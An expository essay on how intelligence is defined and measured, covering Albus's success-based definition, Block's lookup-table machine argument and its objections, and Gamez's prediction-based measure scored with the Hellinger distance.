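|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Resemblance to an intelligent person | A capacity inferred from answers | Probability of success |
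| Standard of comparison | A prototype that varies with culture | Other people in the same population | A stated baseline |
| What can have it | People, many animals and sometimes machines | Mainly people | Any system that senses, decides and acts |
| Does bodily strength count? | Usually not | No | Yes, because the body is part of the system |

The difference between capacity and achieved success matters when someone doesn't try. Suppose a child takes a reasoning test while watching a football match through the window and gets 12 of 30 questions right. The next day, promised a ticket to a match, the same child gets 24 right on a similar test. The psychologist Cyril Burt wrote that in measuring intelligence "we try to rule out the effects of the child's zeal, interest, industry", so he would treat the second score as the better measure. George Stoddard's definition of intelligence, by contrast,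 includes concentrating one's energy and resisting emotional forces.

Albus's definition can be applied only after someone has chosen the criterion for success. The child's success rate by the tester's criterion was 0.4 on the first day and 0.8 on the second, but watching the match on the first day was a success by the child's own criterion. NIST's version of the definition uses the phrase "potential ability", which is closer to Burt's view. But an engineer who has to rely on a system needs to know what it will do under the conditions it will face, including any lack of motivation.

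A strong but dull animal can succeed without much capacity for thought. Suppose an ox and a goat want to reach hay behind a wooden gate. The ox gets in on 95 of 100 days by leaning on the gate until it breaks. The goat gets in on 70 of 100 days by lifting the latch with its nose. Most people would call the goat more intelligent, although the ox succeeds more often.

A defender of Albus's definition can compare each animal with the same body moving at random. If the ox succeeds on 95 days and the goat on 70, but random movement would break the gate on 90 days for the ox and knock the latch open on 2 for the goat, then the ox gains 5 days over chance and the goat gains 68. This baseline removes most of the advantage of strength.

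Measuring how much better an agent does than chance doesn't separate planning from strength in an example from Gamez. Two agents make equally good plans for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to do it. A strong agent that pushed at random would hardly ever leave the rock in the right place, so the successful agent does far better than chance and the weak one does no better. To compare their planning, a tester has to give them equal strength, just as the contest organisers had to swap the delivery robots' controllers.

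### A machine that looks up its replies

All these notions allow a tester to infer intelligence from what a system does. They differ most on whether the right behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent. Block argued that it isn't, using the example of a machine that looks up its replies in a huge table.

Block argued against a definition derived from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. ELIZA had shown how easily judges can be wrong, so he took the judge out of the definition. He considered the claim that intelligence, at least in conversation, is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" because a person who is paralysed or refuses to answer may still be intelligent, as may the bored child.

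His argument runs as follows:

1. If the definition is correct, anything with this capacity is intelligent, whatever happens inside it.
2. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, list all those in which one party always replies sensibly.
3. A machine could find the listed conversations that begin with the judge's remark, pick one at random and type its next sentence. After each new remark, it would search again for conversations that match everything typed so far. It would therefore always reply sensibly.
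4. This machine is not intelligent.

The definition is therefore false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Block calls this conclusion *psychologism*.

In a small version of the machine, the judge has ten possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts three turns. The team needs one reply for each possible history, or 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies. Block suggests that the team might write whatever his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then only has to follow the branch that matches the judge's remarks.

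Most people will accept the first three premises, at least in principle, so the dispute is about the fourth. Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who may seem like a genius to spectators until they learn his method.

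This resembles Lemmon's argument that the designer deserves the credit, but Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had arisen by cosmic accident. His objection is that the machine's processing is too simple. He would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from human minds, but he admits he can't say exactly how rich the processing has to be.

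*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, the machine is no counterexample to a definition based on behaviour. Block had considered the apparent problem that a list of responses written last year contains no sensible response about this week's news. He answered that the programmers could have the machine imitate a castaway who had heard no news for 25 years, since such a person can still be intelligent. A defender of behavioural definitions would therefore need to identify a failing that no intelligent person could share.

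Albus could accept the fourth premise and keep his definition. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, and sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Albus defines intelligence by degrees of successful action, and he was content to apply his definition to a welding robot. He could therefore agree that the lookup machine does not think, even if it is very successful at conversation.

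### Size, speed and cost

Block considers the obvious objection that nobody could build the machine, using an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Storing a single reply to each version of the conversation so far takes much less space, but if the judge makes 50 remarks, the machine still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

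Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition is meant to explain what intelligence is. This is a good answer to a philosopher who offers the definition as an analysis of the concept. It is much less of a threat to a working definition, which only has to be useful for machines that engineers might build or buy. Block anticipates this defence and replies that nobody had given a reason to expect the behavioural definition to be fruitful in psychology. Engineers can answer that their definition lets them compare designs and write tests that a machine can fail.

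He also suggests that a much smaller machine might converse as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. It could use a vocabulary of 850 words and fall back on ELIZA's tricks when it had no stored reply. That machine might be feasible, but it wouldn't reply sensibly to every possible remark and so wouldn't satisfy the definition he was attacking.

Speed is a related problem. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ conversations a second would need 10¹⁴⁸² seconds to search the full list. If it followed branches instead, it would need only one step per remark, but the replies would still have to be stored. If each took up a cubic nanometre, 10⁷⁵⁰ of them would fill a cube with sides of about 10²⁴¹ metres, which light would need more than 10²³² seconds to cross. Block again answers that the speed of light is a matter of physics and has no bearing on the concept of intelligence.

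Requiring an answer within a minute would exclude any such machine that obeys the laws of physics. An observer can check that requirement with a clock, without looking inside the machine, so adding it doesn't mean accepting that internal processing matters. NIST's version of Albus's definition already requires a system to solve its task in good time.

A different reply concerns the resources a machine needs. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to prevent an exponential explosion of search, in which each added step multiplies the work. Each extra exchange multiplies the number of replies the lookup machine must store by 10¹⁵. The philosopher Daniel Dennett therefore favoured a definition that requires sensible replies without such an explosion.

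Block has three answers. First, a condition on search is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adds it accepts psychologism. Second, the condition is either too weak or too strong. If a system only has to postpone the explosion, some version of his machine may pass. If it has to avoid the explosion, people may fail, because human thought may also rely on methods that only postpone it. Third, other machines could meet the condition. One might calculate the movement of every particle in a person's body to predict what that person would type. The work would grow only in proportion to the length of the conversation, yet Block doubts that the machine would be thinking.

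The first answer is weaker against measures that divide success by resources, because an engineer can weigh a machine and measure its electricity use without knowing how it processes information. The third depends on an intuition that many people don't share, especially when the simulation is of a person's brain cells. Block says only that such machines are "arguably" unintelligent and that his case against them is incomplete.

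Even an engineer who defines intelligence purely by results has a good reason to examine a machine's internal processes, because they are evidence of how it will handle untested questions. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible conversations. If a machine answers a thousand questions well by looking them up in a table, the tester should expect it to fail on the first question that isn't there. If it works answers out by general rules, the same thousand successes are better evidence that it will answer new questions well.

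### Understanding and experience

Some people would object that the lookup machine doesn't understand what it types. Block gives the example of someone who knows only English but has memorised suitable replies in Chinese. By Albus's definition, this person acts appropriately if the replies help achieve the goal of the conversation. The definition doesn't require understanding, though understanding may well be the most practical way to succeed, since someone who knows Chinese can also answer questions nobody prepared for.

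The engineering definitions don't mention conscious experience. If two controllers act identically and only one feels anything, they have the same probability of success and the same score. This doesn't imply that experience is useless or that machines lack it. For example, pain may help animals survive by making them protect injured legs, but we can't tell from their survival rate whether they felt pain.

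Gamez thinks intelligence and consciousness are probably not necessarily linked. He argues that engineers can use silicon chips to match human performance on objective tests, but that the resulting systems are unlikely to have the same consciousness as people. He wants separate measures of the two so that researchers can study how they are related.

Laypeople can also separate intelligence from consciousness to some extent. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 people rated how likely a computer was ever to become conscious. The average was 2.28, below the scale's midpoint of 3. They thought a computer was slightly more likely, at 2.62, ever to surpass humans in moral intelligence. But some of the researchers whom Højer and colleagues surveyed suggested self-awareness or being conscious as an additional criterion of intelligence, which a definition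 based on results leaves out.

### Measuring prediction instead of goals

Gamez also proposes a measure of intelligence that doesn't use goals, partly because of the rock. He points out that drinking beer and watching television are rewarding but take little intelligence, and that intelligent people often pursue goals they are unlikely to reach. A machine could also set itself goals that its environment will fulfil without any effort by the machine.

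His measure scores how well a system predicts its own internal states, such as the readings of its sensors. A dog can predict smells that a person can't detect, and a simple robot may sense only distances. Scoring each system on its own states avoids penalising it for failing to predict what it can't sense.

For each prediction, Gamez compares the probabilities that the system assigned, p, with the true ones, q, using a formula called the Hellinger distance:

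H = √[½ Σ (√p − √q)²]

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, and the prediction scores 1 − H. Suppose a robot is about to turn toward a place where there is always a wall.

| Predicted probability of a wall | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.00 |

The calculation sums the scores over all the internal states and times that the predictions cover, and over every state of the environment that the system can distinguish. It then multiplies the total by a measure of how hard the predictions are to compress, so predictions of a monotonous environment score low. Another factor adjusts for similarity between environments. If a robot scores 100 in each of two mazes, its combined score is about 100 when the mazes are nearly identical and close to 200 when they are very different.

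Gamez calls the result crystallised intelligence and calls its rate of change fluid intelligence. The term "fluid" is questionable, because a robot that has learned everything about a maze stops improving, so its fluid intelligence there falls to zero even if it could learn another maze as quickly as before.

He tested the measure on a simulated agent that could turn, move forward and sense walls and rewards in a maze. To find the true probabilities, the program switched off the agent's learning and had it try every movement from every position. The program then switched learning on and compared the agent's predictions with those probabilities as the agent explored. The test shows that the measure can be calculated in a small artificial world, but not that it would rank people or animals sensibly.

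Gamez acknowledges several problems. A robot that knows nothing scores 0.46 for an even guess (third row of the table), so he suggests subtracting the score for random predictions. A system could also earn credit by filling its memory with counters that go up by one every second and predicting them perfectly. He would reduce this credit by measuring how strongly the internal states depend on the environment, perhaps using mutual information. Researchers must also decide which internal states to count, which is especially hard for a brain because they could measure single cells, groups of cells or blood flow.

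The measure handles the rock well, since both agents get the same score if they predict equally well. It also examines a system's internal states, as Block thought any account of intelligence must. But it still depends on an outside judge, who now chooses the states and environments instead of the goals. Nor does it account for what the system does with its predictions, whereas Chen's definition requires the system to benefit from them.
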